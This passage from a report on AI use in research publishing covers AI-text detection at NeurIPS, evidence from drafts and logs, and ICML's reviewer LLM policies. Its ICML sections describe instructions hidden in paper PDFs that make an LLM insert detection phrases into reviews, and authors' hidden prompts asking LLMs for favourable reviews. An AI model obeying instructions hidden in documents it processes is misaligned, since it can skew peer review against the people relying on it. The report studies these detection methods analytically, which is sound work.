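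Of the 969 submissions, 273 (28.2%) scored 100%. The chairs found this surprisingly high and ran the same check on papers from comparable venues, including another NeurIPS track (datasets and evaluations) and FAccT, a conference on the social effects of computing.

| Venue | Papers scoring at least 50% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS position papers, 2025 | 28.5% | 11.9% | 8.2% |
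| NeurIPS position papers, 2026 | 70.5% | 42.7% | 28.2% |
| NeurIPS datasets track, 2025 | 5.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| NeurIPS datasets track, 2026 | 43.7% | 9.3% | 2.1% |
| FAccT, 2022 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FAccT, 2025 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The FAccT papers from 2022 predate ChatGPT and resemble position papers in style, so they show whether Pangram mistakes this kind of writing for AI text. None of the 159 papers scored 50% or higher. AI writing was also spreading quickly in the datasets track, though from a much lower level. The FAccT figures for 2025 are less comparable because they cover only accepted papers, and reviewers may have rejected AI-written ones.

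The chairs then considered whether a little AI text could get a whole 300-word window flagged. They tried windows of about 100 and 50 words on ten position papers they had generated with ChatGPT. With the default windows, all ten papers scored 100%. With 100-word windows, the average was 91%, and seven papers scored at least 90%. With 50-word windows, the average fell to 62%, and none reached 90%. The chairs chose the 100-word windows, accepting that they would miss some AI text in return for locating the rest more precisely. Among the real submissions, the change reduced the proportion scoring at least 90% from 42.7% to 12.7%, and those scoring 100% from 28.2% to 2.2%.

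The chairs also tested which kinds of AI help Pangram flags. They took a 100-word passage from each of ten FAccT papers from 2022 and had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 make changes ranging from correcting the spelling to altering the argument. They also had it write new passages. Pangram flagged the passages where the help was clearly impermissible and none where it was permissible. When GPT-5.5 completed a passage that a human had begun, Pangram never flagged it if the model had written 20% or less.

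The chairs combined the scores with other information about the authors to reach their decisions.

| Decision | Pangram score | Further condition | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject without appeal | At least 90% | None | 77 |
| Reject without appeal | At least 80% | An author had submitted several solo papers, at least one of them scoring this high, or had another desk rejection | 79 |
| Reject without appeal | At least 50% | Authors declared no AI use, or declared nothing | 22 |
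| Ask for evidence | 80% to 90% | None | 123 |

The chairs rejected 178 papers outright, 18.4% of the total. For another 123 (12.7%), they asked authors to provide evidence by 15 June or face rejection too. The first row probably understates how many papers scored at least 90%. If 12.7% of submissions did, that is about 123 papers, and the chairs presumably counted some of them in the next two rows. In that case, about 55 papers scored below 90% and still had no right of appeal.

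### Objections to the decisions

Ten samples are too few to show that false positives are rare. If a detector's false positive rate is *f*, the chance that it flags none of *n* human-written texts is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For ten texts, this chance is still 5% when *f* is 26%, so a clean result can't rule out a rate that high. The 159 FAccT papers are better evidence, but by the same calculation they can't rule out a rate of 1.9%, at which the detector would wrongly flag about 13 of 678 human-written papers. The chairs also relied on internal and external audits that had found a rate below 0.1%.

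Pangram would have to misjudge most of a paper's windows to give it a score of 80% by mistake. This is very unlikely by chance, but it could happen if something about the author's style misleads the detector throughout. The author's other papers would then probably score highly too. In the second row of the table, a high score or a desk rejection on another paper counts as additional evidence, although the same error may affect both papers.

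The lower threshold of 50% is harder to defend because it relies on the declarations being checked. The chairs were using a detector to check declarations, yet a declaration of no AI use lowered the score they needed to reject a paper. There is some logic in this, since admitting to copy-editing gives an innocent explanation for a moderate score and denying all AI use does not. But if the denial is true, the score must be an error, and a high threshold is the main protection against errors. An honest author with a mistaken score of 60% would have had the paper rejected after declaring no AI use, but not after declaring copy-editing. Authors who declared nothing are a different matter, since the call for papers required a statement, but the published figures don't separate them from authors who declared no AI use.

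The right to appeal was also limited. Authors with borderline scores could submit evidence, but the 178 rejections were final "under standard circumstances". Appeals are useful even when the evidence seems strong, because they are how a conference discovers that its evidence was weaker than it thought. ICLR was more cautious with its 2026 papers and did not treat a detector's score as sufficient grounds for rejection.

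The chairs accepted that authors could use AI responsibly by verifying every line and using it only to rephrase their own ideas. But readers can't tell from the finished paper whether authors did this, so reviewers must either trust the authors or check everything themselves. The chairs thought that the number of apparently non-compliant papers had made declarations an insufficient safeguard. Their main argument was that authors who use AI extensively should document what they do, and that the research community should not have to do the work of drawing finer distinctions. They also saw little benefit from AI drafting to offset this burden, at least for papers that consist mostly of argument. They wrote that AI text is "often slick" but can depart from what the authors meant.

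This is a good argument for requiring records, but a weaker one for rejecting papers based on a detector score, because the score can wrongly flag someone who used no AI and so put no extra burden on anyone. The chairs tried to reduce that risk by setting conservative thresholds, and acknowledged that their approach would not be final.

The outcomes of the appeals could have provided a valuable check on the detector by indicating how often papers with high scores had convincing drafts. In its June newsletter, NeurIPS (2026) repeated the numbers of papers rejected and queried but gave no outcomes, and it does not appear to have published any since.

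### Independent tests

Later research suggests that the chairs wrongly rejected few papers but probably missed many that AI had written. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, tested the same version of Pangram on 5,000 abstracts published in *PNAS* between 2009 and 2018. Pangram flagged one of them, a false positive rate of 0.02% (95% confidence interval 0.0005% to 0.11%). They also had 23 LLM versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba each rewrite 400 abstracts. Pangram labelled 6.5% to 79.8% of these rewrites as fully human-written, depending on the model. It missed 45% of rewrites in the health sciences and 27% in the social sciences.

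Whether a detector catches AI use therefore depends partly on which LLM the author chose. The figures don't apply directly to the NeurIPS papers, because an abstract is much shorter than a paper and published abstracts have already been edited. Pangram also retired this version on 30 September 2026, so later versions need to be tested separately.

To find out why detection fails, Nakajima and Mizuno trained their own detectors, set to flag 1% of human-written abstracts. A detector trained on a particular LLM's rewrites typically caught 99.9% of them. A detector trained only on the same company's earlier models still caught more than 85% of the rewrites from 18 of 20 new versions. It caught only 26.6% and 3.8% of the rewrites from the other two, which each began a new generation of models.

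These two versions also differed most in vocabulary from their nearest predecessors. Nakajima and Mizuno measured this difference on a scale from 0, for identical word frequencies, to 1, for no words in common. Across all pairs of versions, the greater the difference, the worse a detector trained on one version did on the other (rank correlation −0.85). A detector that has learned which words one model uses often may fail on a new model with a different vocabulary.

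Retraining on every new model doesn't entirely solve the problem. Nakajima and Mizuno first ran 23 detectors side by side, one for each LLM version, and flagged an abstract if any of them did. This caught nearly all the rewrites. If the detectors had made independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm on a human-written abstract would have been

*1 − 0.99²³ ≈ 21%*

The detectors' errors overlapped, so the actual figure was 11.9%. A single detector trained on a mixture of all 23 versions flagged only 0.8% of human-written abstracts, but it missed a third of the newest model's rewrites.

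Other tests of commercial detectors have produced similarly few false positives. Jabarian and Imas tested four detectors on 1,992 human-written passages from before 2020 and on passages of similar length and content from four LLMs. Pangram's false positive rate was below 1% in every genre, and GPTZero's and Originality.ai's stayed below 3%. An older open-source detector wrongly flagged 31% to 78% of human-written passages, depending on the genre. The results are probably favourable to all four detectors, because Jabarian and Imas chose the thresholds that worked best on the same passages. The passages came from novels, news, blogs, reviews and résumés, so the results are weak evidence of how the detectors perform on research papers.

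Epoch AI included scientific writing when it tested three AI-text detectors in the versions available in June 2026. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human passages, while Originality.ai flagged 19, mostly fiction. All three caught almost every AI passage written from a simple instruction, but they missed 10% to 18% of AI passages with a less typical style, including about a quarter or more of the scientific ones. So a low score is poor evidence that a declaration of no AI use is true.

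Even good detectors can disagree about a particular text. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared an earlier version of Pangram with GPTZero on 1,000 articles, half of which Pangram had labelled as AI-generated. GPTZero labelled 108 of those 500 as human-written and flagged 10 of the 500 that Pangram had labelled as human. For *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), researchers checked 20,100 web pages that they had reason to believe contained no AI text. An open-source detector flagged 1,593 of them, and the newer Pangram 4 flagged two. An editor's report that a detector flagged a paper is therefore of little use without the detector's name and version.

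### When an LLM has only polished the text

Many declarations state that AI helped only with language, so editors need to know how detectors treat AI-polished text. In *Almost AI, Almost Human*, Saha and Feizi (2025) had five LLMs polish 300 human-written texts from before LLMs were in wide use. They varied the degree of polishing and tested 12 detectors on the roughly 14,700 resulting samples. When they told one older, smaller LLM to make only extremely minor changes, the commercial detectors Pangram, GPTZero and ZeroGPT flagged 43%, 65% and 32% of the texts, respectively.

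These results seem to contradict the chairs' test, in which Pangram flagged no permissible editing. The difference may come from improvements to Pangram in the year between the tests, or from the LLM that did the polishing. Saha and Feizi discarded samples whose meaning had drifted too far from the original. This removed more than a third of the samples that the older LLM had polished to varying degrees, but only 4% of those from the newer GPT-4o. The older model evidently often changed more than it should have, so some of the flagged texts may have been more than lightly polished.

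Several of the detectors also flagged lightly polished and heavily rewritten texts at similar rates. One flagged 48% of texts after minor changes and 52% after major ones. A score from such a detector doesn't show whether an author used an LLM to correct the grammar or to rewrite the paper. The detectors flagged scientific abstracts less often than other genres, but on average they still flagged 16% to 31% of abstracts with extremely minor changes.

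Some detectors have a "mixed" label for text that is part human and part AI. This label seems to suit polished text, but it increases the risk of accusing someone who used no AI. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran GPTZero and Pangram on university application essays from before ChatGPT. Both rarely labelled these essays as AI-generated. But when the researchers counted mixed labels as AI use and accepted less confident verdicts, GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold. Pangram's also rose considerably when they counted mixed labels. An institution can therefore lose most of the benefit of an accurate detector by flagging mixed or less confident results.

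### Authors who write in a second language

Non-native speakers of English face a particular risk of being wrongly flagged. Early detectors often treated simple, predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language may use more of it. Nakajima and Mizuno cite earlier research that found higher false positive rates for non-native writers, but didn't test this themselves. *PNAS* publishes authors from many countries, so a single false positive among 5,000 of its abstracts is somewhat reassuring, but those authors had passed a selective journal's review, and many had probably had help with their English.

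According to *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026), the version of Pangram released in May 2026 has a lower false positive rate on non-native English than earlier versions. This doesn't establish that native and non-native writers now face the same risk of being wrongly flagged. Finding out would require a test that includes drafts non-native speakers certainly wrote without AI and reports results separately for native and non-native writers.

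Wolfrath and colleagues found that Originality.ai flagged 8.6% of global health articles in *JAMA Network Open*, the highest share of any field and about three times the average. They suggest that authors in this field may more often use LLMs for help with English, but note that writing in a second language may also affect the detector's results. Flag rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations, because authors' actual AI use in real submissions is unknown.

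The NeurIPS rule allowed copy-editing, which authors with weaker English have the most reason to use. Some may also write first in their own language and have an LLM translate, which the chairs classed as borderline permissible. An author could therefore have developed every argument alone, declared the translation honestly and still have had to explain a high detector score.

### Drafts and version histories

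The chairs gave authors a way to provide that explanation for the 123 borderline papers. Authors had to link to an online copy of the paper with its version history and identify three versions in it. The first was a "pre-AI" draft showing that they had developed the substance themselves. The second was the text immediately after the most substantial AI edits, and the third was the paper they submitted. They also had to submit an analysis showing that the AI edits had added no new substantive content and that humans had properly checked the result.

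Unlike a detector, drafts can show what the AI changed. Suppose a position paper argues that conferences should pay their reviewers. If the early draft already contains every argument and every reply to an objection, the LLM probably just rephrased them. If the best reply first appears after the AI edits, the chairs can ask the authors whether it came from the LLM or they thought of it themselves in the meantime.

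The request worked less well for authors who had used no AI, who had the strongest complaint, because they had no "post-AI" version to identify. They could only submit an ordinary version history and hope the chairs accepted it as one of the "well-motivated equivalents" they were willing to consider. The call for papers had required a statement and an attestation but hadn't told authors to keep their drafts. Someone who wrote in a program that saves only the latest version might have had nothing to show, even if their declaration was honest. The chairs expect such records to become standard, which would be fairer if conferences announced the requirement before authors began to write.

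A version history without marked AI edits provides weaker evidence. It records when text entered the document and how it changed. If a paper grew gradually over weeks, with abandoned paragraphs, an LLM is less likely to have written it all in one go. A finished page that appears suddenly is ambiguous, because authors also paste text from their own notes and earlier papers. Either way, the history does not show where the ideas came from.

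### Logs of AI conversations

A conversation log gives the most direct evidence of what an AI contributed. It could show whether an LLM proposed a lemma or only found a mistake in the researcher's version, which drafts of the paper probably wouldn't reveal. It could also confirm details that some journals require, such as the prompts, dates and model version. Logs are therefore best suited to checking specific claims about AI use, for example that a model classified patient records with a particular prompt.

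Chat logs are less useful for showing that a declaration is complete. A log covers one user's conversations with one service, but a research team may have several members who each use several tools. An editor could not see that other help in the log. A log may also omit the most important step, such as the hour an author spent checking the model's suggestion with pen and paper.

### The cost of records

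Reading these records also takes time. If each of the 123 NeurIPS cases took two hours, the chairs would have needed 246 hours for a track with fewer than a thousand submissions. If ICLR had asked for drafts from the same proportion of its 19,525 submissions in 2026, it would have had about 2,500 cases to read, which would have taken 5,000 hours. Authors also have to save drafts, find the relevant versions and write the analysis. Most researchers in the Oxford University Press survey kept no record of their AI use, so few are prepared for this.

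Records can also expose far more than the editor needs. A version history may contain private comments between co-authors, claims they dropped because the evidence was poor, and when each of them worked. It usually reveals their names, so reviewers who don't know the authors' identities must not see it. A conversation log may be even more sensitive. If the researcher who studied kidney damage pasted hospital records into the conversation, sharing the log could breach the patients' confidentiality.

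Editors can limit the intrusion by requesting records only after a specific concern arises, accepting extracts, and restricting who may read them. They could also promise to delete the records after the decision. The NeurIPS chairs got Pangram to agree not to retain any data, but they didn't say in their announcement how long they would keep the authors' drafts.

### Declarations that no record can confirm

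Records can disprove a declaration more easily than they can confirm one. A log that shows an LLM drafting the introduction refutes the statement that AI only corrected the grammar. But drafts and logs cannot prove that an author used no AI, because the author may have had other conversations with an LLM that do not appear in them. Someone has to watch the work being done, as in a supervised examination, to be confident that no AI was used.

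Writing records and detectors also can't verify a statement that all the ideas are the authors' own. An idea may come from a conversation with an LLM months before anyone opens a document, and an author may have forgotten its origin. A detector can't reveal this because the author may have written every word of the paper.

Records can also only partly confirm that the authors checked the AI's output. Their later edits to it show that they corrected something, and saved test results show that they ran the code. But an author who read a passage carefully and found nothing to correct leaves the same version history as one who never read it. An editor could learn more by asking the author why the passage is right.

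## AI use by peer reviewers

Peer reviewers usually ask authors about AI use, and many now use LLMs themselves. Rules tend to be stricter for reviewers than for authors, because a review is valuable mainly as a particular expert's own judgement. Reviewers also hold unpublished work in confidence, and a chatbot's owner may store whatever they paste into it. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health barred its reviewers from using generative AI to analyse or critique grant applications, as Rao, Kumar and colleagues note in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (2025). NeurIPS forbade its 2026 reviewers to upload papers to chatbots because this breaches confidentiality, but let them use chatbots for background research, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*.

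Running a model privately would solve the confidentiality problem, but not the problem of judgement. AI reviews are not necessarily bad. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found them better, on every measure they could construct, than reviews by well-paid experts that editors and authors had considered unusually good. They also cite two comparisons with opposite results. In one, human reviewers of 119 *BMJ Open* articles raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. In the other, two editors at a cardiology journal, who didn't know which reviews were AI-written, preferred the AI reviews of 40 manuscripts on five of seven criteria.

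Even an excellent AI review misleads an editor who thinks a human expert wrote it. Editors can generate AI reviews themselves, and the AAAI conference did so openly in 2026, adding one labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. They recruit several people because they want separate opinions. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 20% chance of missing a serious flaw. If they work independently, the chance that all three miss it is

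*0.2³ = 0.8%*

If all three reviewers paste in output from the same model, and it makes the same mistake each time, the chance is 20%, and the editor sees three reviews that seem to confirm one another.

### ICML's two policies

ICML banned reviewers from using LLMs in 2025. Before its 2026 conference, the organisers surveyed past reviewers. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 40% strongly preferred a ban and about 30% strongly preferred to use LLMs. Only 74 people answered that question, but the split led ICML to adopt two policies at once.

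The conservative policy banned LLMs at every stage of reviewing, except for inadvertent use in tools such as web search and spelling checkers. The permissive policy let reviewers use an LLM to understand the paper, explore related work and polish their own text. They could upload the paper if the service didn't train on it and limited how long it kept the data. They could not ask the LLM to summarise the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses, suggest questions for the authors, or outline or write the review. In ICML's example of good practice, the reviewer uses an LLM to explain the mathematics while reading the paper, writes an assessment without it, and then uses it only to polish the wording.

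Agarwal and colleagues allowed polishing with an LLM under the permissive policy because about 70% of the past reviewers they surveyed were likely to use one for this, and about 40% said that a ban on writing help would hamper them or might lead them to stop reviewing. They knew that allowing it would make the policy harder to enforce, since a detector that flags AI-edited text can't distinguish polishing from delegation.

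Authors could insist on the conservative policy, which banned LLM use in reviewing, or allow either policy for their paper. Those who insisted on the ban had to be willing to follow it when they reviewed other people's papers. Authors insisted on the ban for 29% of the 23,918 main-track papers. Of the 16,824 reviewers whom ICML asked in advance, 16% preferred the ban, 34% preferred the permissive policy and 50% would accept either. ICML then gave each reviewer one policy for all their papers, and put nobody who had chosen the permissive policy under the ban. Papers under the ban went only to reviewers under the ban, while other papers could go to reviewers under either policy.

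ICML showed reviewers their policy in the reviewing system and repeated it on every paper they were assigned. On the main-track review form, reviewers also had to affirm that they had fully complied with their assigned policy and that they understood a breach could lead to the rejection of their own papers.

### Two phrases out of 170,000

ICML checked these declarations with a method based on the work of Rao and colleagues. It hid instructions in each paper's PDF for an LLM to include two particular phrases in any review it wrote. A human reader would not normally see these instructions, but an LLM would process them. For each paper, ICML drew the two phrases at random from a dictionary of 170,000 and later searched the paper's reviews for them.

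The number of possible pairs is

*170,000 × 169,999 / 2 ≈ 14.4 billion*

A human review may contain several phrases from the dictionary by coincidence, which raises the chance of a false match. If it contains *m* of them, the chance that these include both chosen phrases is

*m(m − 1)/2 ÷ 14.4 billion*

A review with eight dictionary phrases has about a one in 500 million chance of a false match. Reviewers under the ban wrote roughly 53,000 reviews, so if each contained eight such phrases, the chance of at least one false match among them would be about 0.0001. Eight is only an illustration, but ICML also calculated 0.0001 for its actual check. Statisticians call this the family-wise error rate, meaning the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests. If the check had relied on a single phrase, and every review contained eight dictionary phrases, ICML could have expected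 two or three false matches.

The calculation depends on ICML choosing the phrases at random and independently of what reviewers write. A reviewer whose natural style resembles an LLM's may repeatedly trigger an AI-text detector, but is hardly more likely than anyone else to use two randomly chosen phrases. Rao and colleagues prove a general version of this result without assumptions about how humans write. Their tests produced no false positives on more than ten thousand reviews.

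The method misses many more cases than it wrongly flags. A reviewer can find and delete the instructions, paste in the text without them, or rewrite the output. Rao and colleagues had found that one kind of hidden marker, an invented citation, appeared in 98.6% of LLM-generated reviews on average, and that over 94% of marked reviews kept their marker after another LLM paraphrased them. In ICML's own tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models obeyed the instructions more than 80% of the time, but the tests did not measure how often a reviewer would leave the phrases in.

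### 497 rejected papers

In March 2026, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues reported in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that the check had caught 795 reviews by 506 reviewers under the ban. A person looked at every flagged review to make sure the reviewer wasn't simply pointing out the hidden text. ICML deleted these reviews. It also removed 51 reviewers from the pool and deleted all their reviews, because it had flagged more than half of each one's reviews.

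ICML requires one author of each submission to be nominated as a reciprocal reviewer, who reviews other papers in return for having the submission reviewed. Of the 506 people caught, 398 were reciprocal reviewers for papers still under consideration. ICML desk rejected the 497 papers for which they had been nominated, about 2% of all submissions. The other 108 had no such paper, so they lost only their reviews for the same breach.

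The same test flagged about 2.9% of roughly 34,000 reviews under the permissive policy, compared with 1.5% under the ban. ICML took no action on the reviews flagged under the permissive policy, where a match did not prove a breach. Both phrases could have ended up in a review if the reviewer had uploaded the paper legitimately and then asked the LLM to polish the review in the same conversation.

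### Was the check fair?

NeurIPS also used hidden instructions in 2026, and some of its reviewers objected. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, wrote that a trap that presumes bad faith "corrodes the relationship the whole system depends on". Peer review relies on trust because nobody watches a reviewer read, but authors also have to trust reviewers to keep their promises, and ICML's reviewers had agreed not to use LLMs. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that ICML's method was publicly known for almost the entire review period, and it still caught hundreds of people.

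Some authors have hidden instructions of their own in papers, telling LLMs to write a favourable review. ICML calls this misconduct, and ICLR treats it as collusion if it produces a positive review. A 2025 ICML statement, reproduced in Willison (2025), addresses the apparent hypocrisy of organisers using the same technique by distinguishing prompts meant to obtain a good review from prompts meant to detect LLM use. The distinction is sound, because a phrase that reveals who wrote a review need not change its verdict. ICML's success nevertheless suggests a risk in its permissive policy, since an LLM that follows the organisers' hidden text might also follow an author's.

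Hidden instructions can also harm authors by accident. Auer sometimes converts papers to Word, which reveals some hidden text. The Transmitter reports that he initially rejected one NeurIPS paper because he thought its authors had planted the instructions, and withdrew the flag only after finding them in a second paper. The NeurIPS committee told reviewers who noticed the text not to penalise the papers, but a reviewer who never mentioned it would not have received that message. Telling all reviewers in advance would be safer, and ICML's experience suggests that a conference would still catch careless reviewers.

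It isn't clear that the NeurIPS check was as reliable as ICML's. One of its phrases was "The claims of the paper", which a human reviewer could easily write. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed. ICML's very low error rate comes from drawing rare combinations at random for each paper, so it doesn't apply to the NeurIPS check if NeurIPS used the same few phrases throughout. The organisers declined to discuss the details because that would make the method less effective.

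The most serious complaint about ICML's penalty is that it can punish co-authors. A student might have a paper rejected because a colleague submitted a chatbot's review of somebody else's work. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* had warned that if an author broke the LLM policy while reviewing, all of that author's submissions might be rejected regardless of merit. Without such a rule, a careless reviewer would have little to lose, and co-authors have some say in whom they nominate. But they had no practical way to supervise that person, because ICML showed each reviewer's assigned policy only to that reviewer. Temporarily banning the reviewer from submitting papers would punish the person responsible, though it would give co-authors less reason to choose carefully.

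Briefly's *Major conference catches illicit AI use* quotes one researcher's prediction that the penalties would "only demotivate all the reviewers", who would get around the ban and let LLMs write their reviews. Nihar Shah, the conference's scientific integrity chair, told The Transmitter that researchers had shown "overwhelming support", but Shah co-developed the method, so this isn't a neutral assessment. ICML claimed only that the flagged reviewers had used an LLM after agreeing not to, not that their reviews were poor or their intentions bad.

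### Did the policies change the reviews?

ICML's two policies allowed it to run an experiment, which Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*. Several of them also organised the conference. They took the 16,877 papers whose authors allowed the permissive policy and moved a random 10% to the ban.

| Average outcome | Moved to the ban (1,686 papers) | Permissive policy (15,191 papers) |
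|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Score, from 1 to 6 | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Reviewer's confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Length of review, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |
| Area chairs' quality rating, from −2.5 to 2.5 | −0.05 | 0.03 |

Only the differences in length and quality were too large for chance to readily explain. The distribution of confidence scores differed slightly, but the average did not. Longer reviews tended to get better quality ratings, and adjusting for length halved the difference in quality.

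Kim and colleagues also randomised reviewers who were willing to follow either policy and whose assigned papers all allowed LLMs, putting 1,008 under the ban and 912 under the permissive policy. They then compared reviews of the same paper, using the 940 papers that had at least one reviewer from each group. Reviews under the permissive policy were 199 characters longer on average. Scores differed by 0.002 points (95% confidence interval −0.067 to 0.071), and quality ratings didn't differ detectably.

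These results are good evidence that an author's choice to allow LLMs in review at ICML made little difference to the paper's prospects. LLMs may still affect reviewers' judgement.

Both groups contained LLM users, so the experiment compared more use with less. Roughly,

*effect of the policy = change in the share of reviewers using LLMs × average effect of using one*

Kim and colleagues ran Pangram on 500 reviews from each group of randomised reviewers. It classified 51.8% of reviews under the ban as AI-generated or mixed, compared with 64.6% under the permissive policy. If the policy changed LLM use by only those 13 percentage points, a policy effect of 0.071 would mean that using an LLM raised a score by about 0.55 points, which is large given that papers' average scores had a standard deviation of about 0.7. The true change in use was probably greater, because detectors miss uses such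 as asking for explanations. In the survey described below, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban and 91.5% under the permissive policy reported using an LLM. A change of that size would lower the upper limit to about 0.1 points. The experiment therefore rules out a large average effect only if the policy changed behaviour about as much as the survey suggests.

An average can also hide effects that cancel out. If LLMs led reviewers to overrate polished but shallow papers and underrate unusual ones, the wrong papers could be accepted without any change in the average score or the acceptance rate. To detect this, researchers would need an independent measure of which papers deserved acceptance. The area chairs' ratings don't provide one because the chairs were rating the reviews, not the papers. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that an LLM may make a review look better without making it more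 accurate.

The experiment also did not test what happens when reviewers delegate their judgement, because both policies forbade that. A reviewer who reads a paper closely and one who copies an LLM's verdict can both give it a 3, but the editor learns what an expert thinks only from the first.

### Admitted and detected use

In July 2026, after the review process ended, Kim and colleagues invited ICML's reviewers and chairs to take an anonymous survey. Of 732 reviewers who said they had been under the ban, 165 (22.5%) reported using an LLM. Of 425 under the permissive policy, 155 (36.5%) reported at least one use that the policy explicitly prohibited. The main-track form had required reviewers to declare compliance, so most of these people had presumably made a false declaration.

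| Measure | What it counts | Under the ban | Under the permissive policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden phrases | Reviews containing both phrases | 1.5% | 2.9%, not all of them breaches |
| Anonymous survey | Reviewers reporting a forbidden use | 22.5% | 36.5% |
| Pangram, randomised reviewers | Reviews classified as AI-generated or mixed | 51.8% | 64.6%, including permitted polishing |

The 22.5% and 1.5% figures cannot be compared directly, because the survey counted reviewers, while the 1.5% is a share of reviews. About 63% of ICML's reviewers, or some 11,000 people, were under the ban, and ICML caught 506 of them, or between 4% and 5%. The survey excluded people who had been caught. If 22.5% of the remaining reviewers used an LLM, almost 2,400 more people would have broken the ban, and ICML would have caught about one in six offenders.

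Even this estimate is shaky, because only about 7% of reviewers took the survey. Winners of ICML's top reviewing award made up 41% of respondents, compared with 25% of all reviewers. Adjusting for awards barely changed the results (23.3% and 35.9%), but it can't correct for other differences. Conscientious reviewers may have been more willing to answer, and some respondents may not have trusted the promise of anonymity. Both would make the survey's estimate too low. People who used LLMs may also have been keener to discuss them, which would make it too high.

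The two methods also detected different kinds of use. A reviewer who asked an LLM to explain one equation or tidy up a paragraph had broken the ban and might admit it in the survey, but would probably not have triggered the hidden instructions. The check targeted reviewers who uploaded the paper and copied the LLM's answer, and it may have caught a much larger share of them.

Under the permissive policy, 24.2% of reviewers used an LLM to brainstorm feedback or questions, 16.2% to draft an outline or parts of the review, and 14.8% to identify strengths or weaknesses. Many also used one in ways the policy didn't clearly address, such as checking technical correctness (40.7%) and expanding notes into full text (22.8%). Helping a reviewer understand a paper is hard to separate from reviewing it. For example, an LLM that explains a step in a proof has begun to review the paper if it adds that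 the step is wrong.

Reviewers who admitted doubtful uses often blamed their workload or said they were unsure what was allowed. One wrote that an LLM may sometimes have influenced them to change their final judgement. Still, 82.6% of LLM users said they would stand behind every substantive claim in their reviews. They were willing to take responsibility, but a reviewer can stand behind a criticism that came from an LLM. The ban did restrain many people, since 61.7% of the reviewers who used no LLM and explained why said they were following the policy.

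### ICLR's self-written assessments

ICLR required its 2026 reviewers to disclose AI use, even if it was cosmetic. In November 2025, Pangram's makers estimated that 21% of about 70,000 reviews were AI-generated (Emi, 2025, *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*). ICLR responded by running two detectors on every review and telling area chairs which reviews both detectors had flagged as entirely LLM-generated. Area chairs treated this as one sign of low quality, like extreme brevity. Reviewers whom area chairs repeatedly flagged for poor reviews would lose their place in the pool.

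For 2027, ICLR lets reviewers use AI to help with their writing, but asks for evidence as well as a declaration. If an LLM generates or edits any part of a review, the reviewer must submit the original assessment they wrote themselves and their exchanges with the LLM. The paper's authors never see this material, but senior area chairs and program chairs may use it to check the quality and integrity of the review. ICLR treats it as misrepresentation if a reviewer uses AI to write the original assessment, or if that assessment differs substantially from the final review. It may then reject all of the reviewer's papers or restrict future submissions.

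ICLR's requirement resembles the "pre-AI" drafts that NeurIPS requested for position papers, except that ICLR announced it in advance. It is also better suited to reviews, where the question is whether the reviewer formed a judgement before using an LLM. If a reviewer's original notes say that the experiments look sound but the proof was too hard to follow, and the final review confidently rejects the proof, a chair can see that the criticism probably came from the LLM and ask about it. ICML's hidden phrases could have shown only that the reviewer had used an LLM.

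The rule depends on reviewers admitting that they used AI. Those who do must write an assessment, save the conversation and expose both to scrutiny, all of which a reviewer can avoid by submitting the LLM's review without disclosing it. ICLR reserves the right to use detectors, but a reviewer could still reword an AI answer, present it as their original assessment and leave out the conversation it came from. ICLR itself points out one advantage of the burden, which is that reviewers may decide it is easier to submit their unpolished text.

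Checking the material will also be difficult. ICLR 2027 received about 56,000 to 60,000 papers, according to figures that Hiemstra (2026) posted. At the previous year's rate of nearly four reviews per paper, it would need more than 200,000 reviews. If half of them came with an original assessment and chairs spent five minutes comparing each review with its assessment, the checks would take more than 8,000 hours. Realistically, chairs can check only a sample or the reviews that draw complaints.

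Other organisers are trying lighter or more controlled versions. QIP's *Policy for AI in Reviewing* lets reviewers for the 2027 quantum information conference use AI if they evaluate the paper personally and describe the use in a field on the form. NeurIPS built an LLM into the reviewing system for volunteers at its 2026 conference. Its *AI reviewing experiment* randomly assigns each of their papers to a review without assistance, with open-ended use of the LLM or with more structured guidance, and area chairs rate the results without knowing which method was used. Because NeurIPS runs the LLM, it can study the conversations directly instead of relying on reviewers to report them, though it can't see what they ask other chatbots.

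ICLR does not appear to have published any results from its new rule by early December 2026, so nobody outside the conference knows how many reviewers declared AI use or how often their assessments failed to match. The nearest evidence from the autumn comes from PREreview, a site where researchers publish reviews of preprints. Sansing (2026), in *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews*, reports that PREreview sometimes finds reviews that seem AI-written but don't declare it. It has also noticed reviewers who follow the disclosure rule but publish several reviews in very quick succession, which leaves room for doubt about how carefully they read the papers.

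## Disclosure in mathematics, where proofs can be checked by machine

Referees in mathematics have to judge whether a proof is right, and a computer can now do part of that job better than they can. If a computer has confirmed every step of a proof, the theorem is true whether a person or an LLM found it, so the purpose of declaring AI use is less obvious. In a medical study, by contrast, a reader who learns that an LLM wrote the code knows where to look for errors.

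### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics precisely enough that a computer can check it. A small program takes definitions, a theorem and a proof, and checks that each step of the proof follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that this certifies correctness considerably beyond what mathematicians normally demand of a journal paper (Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

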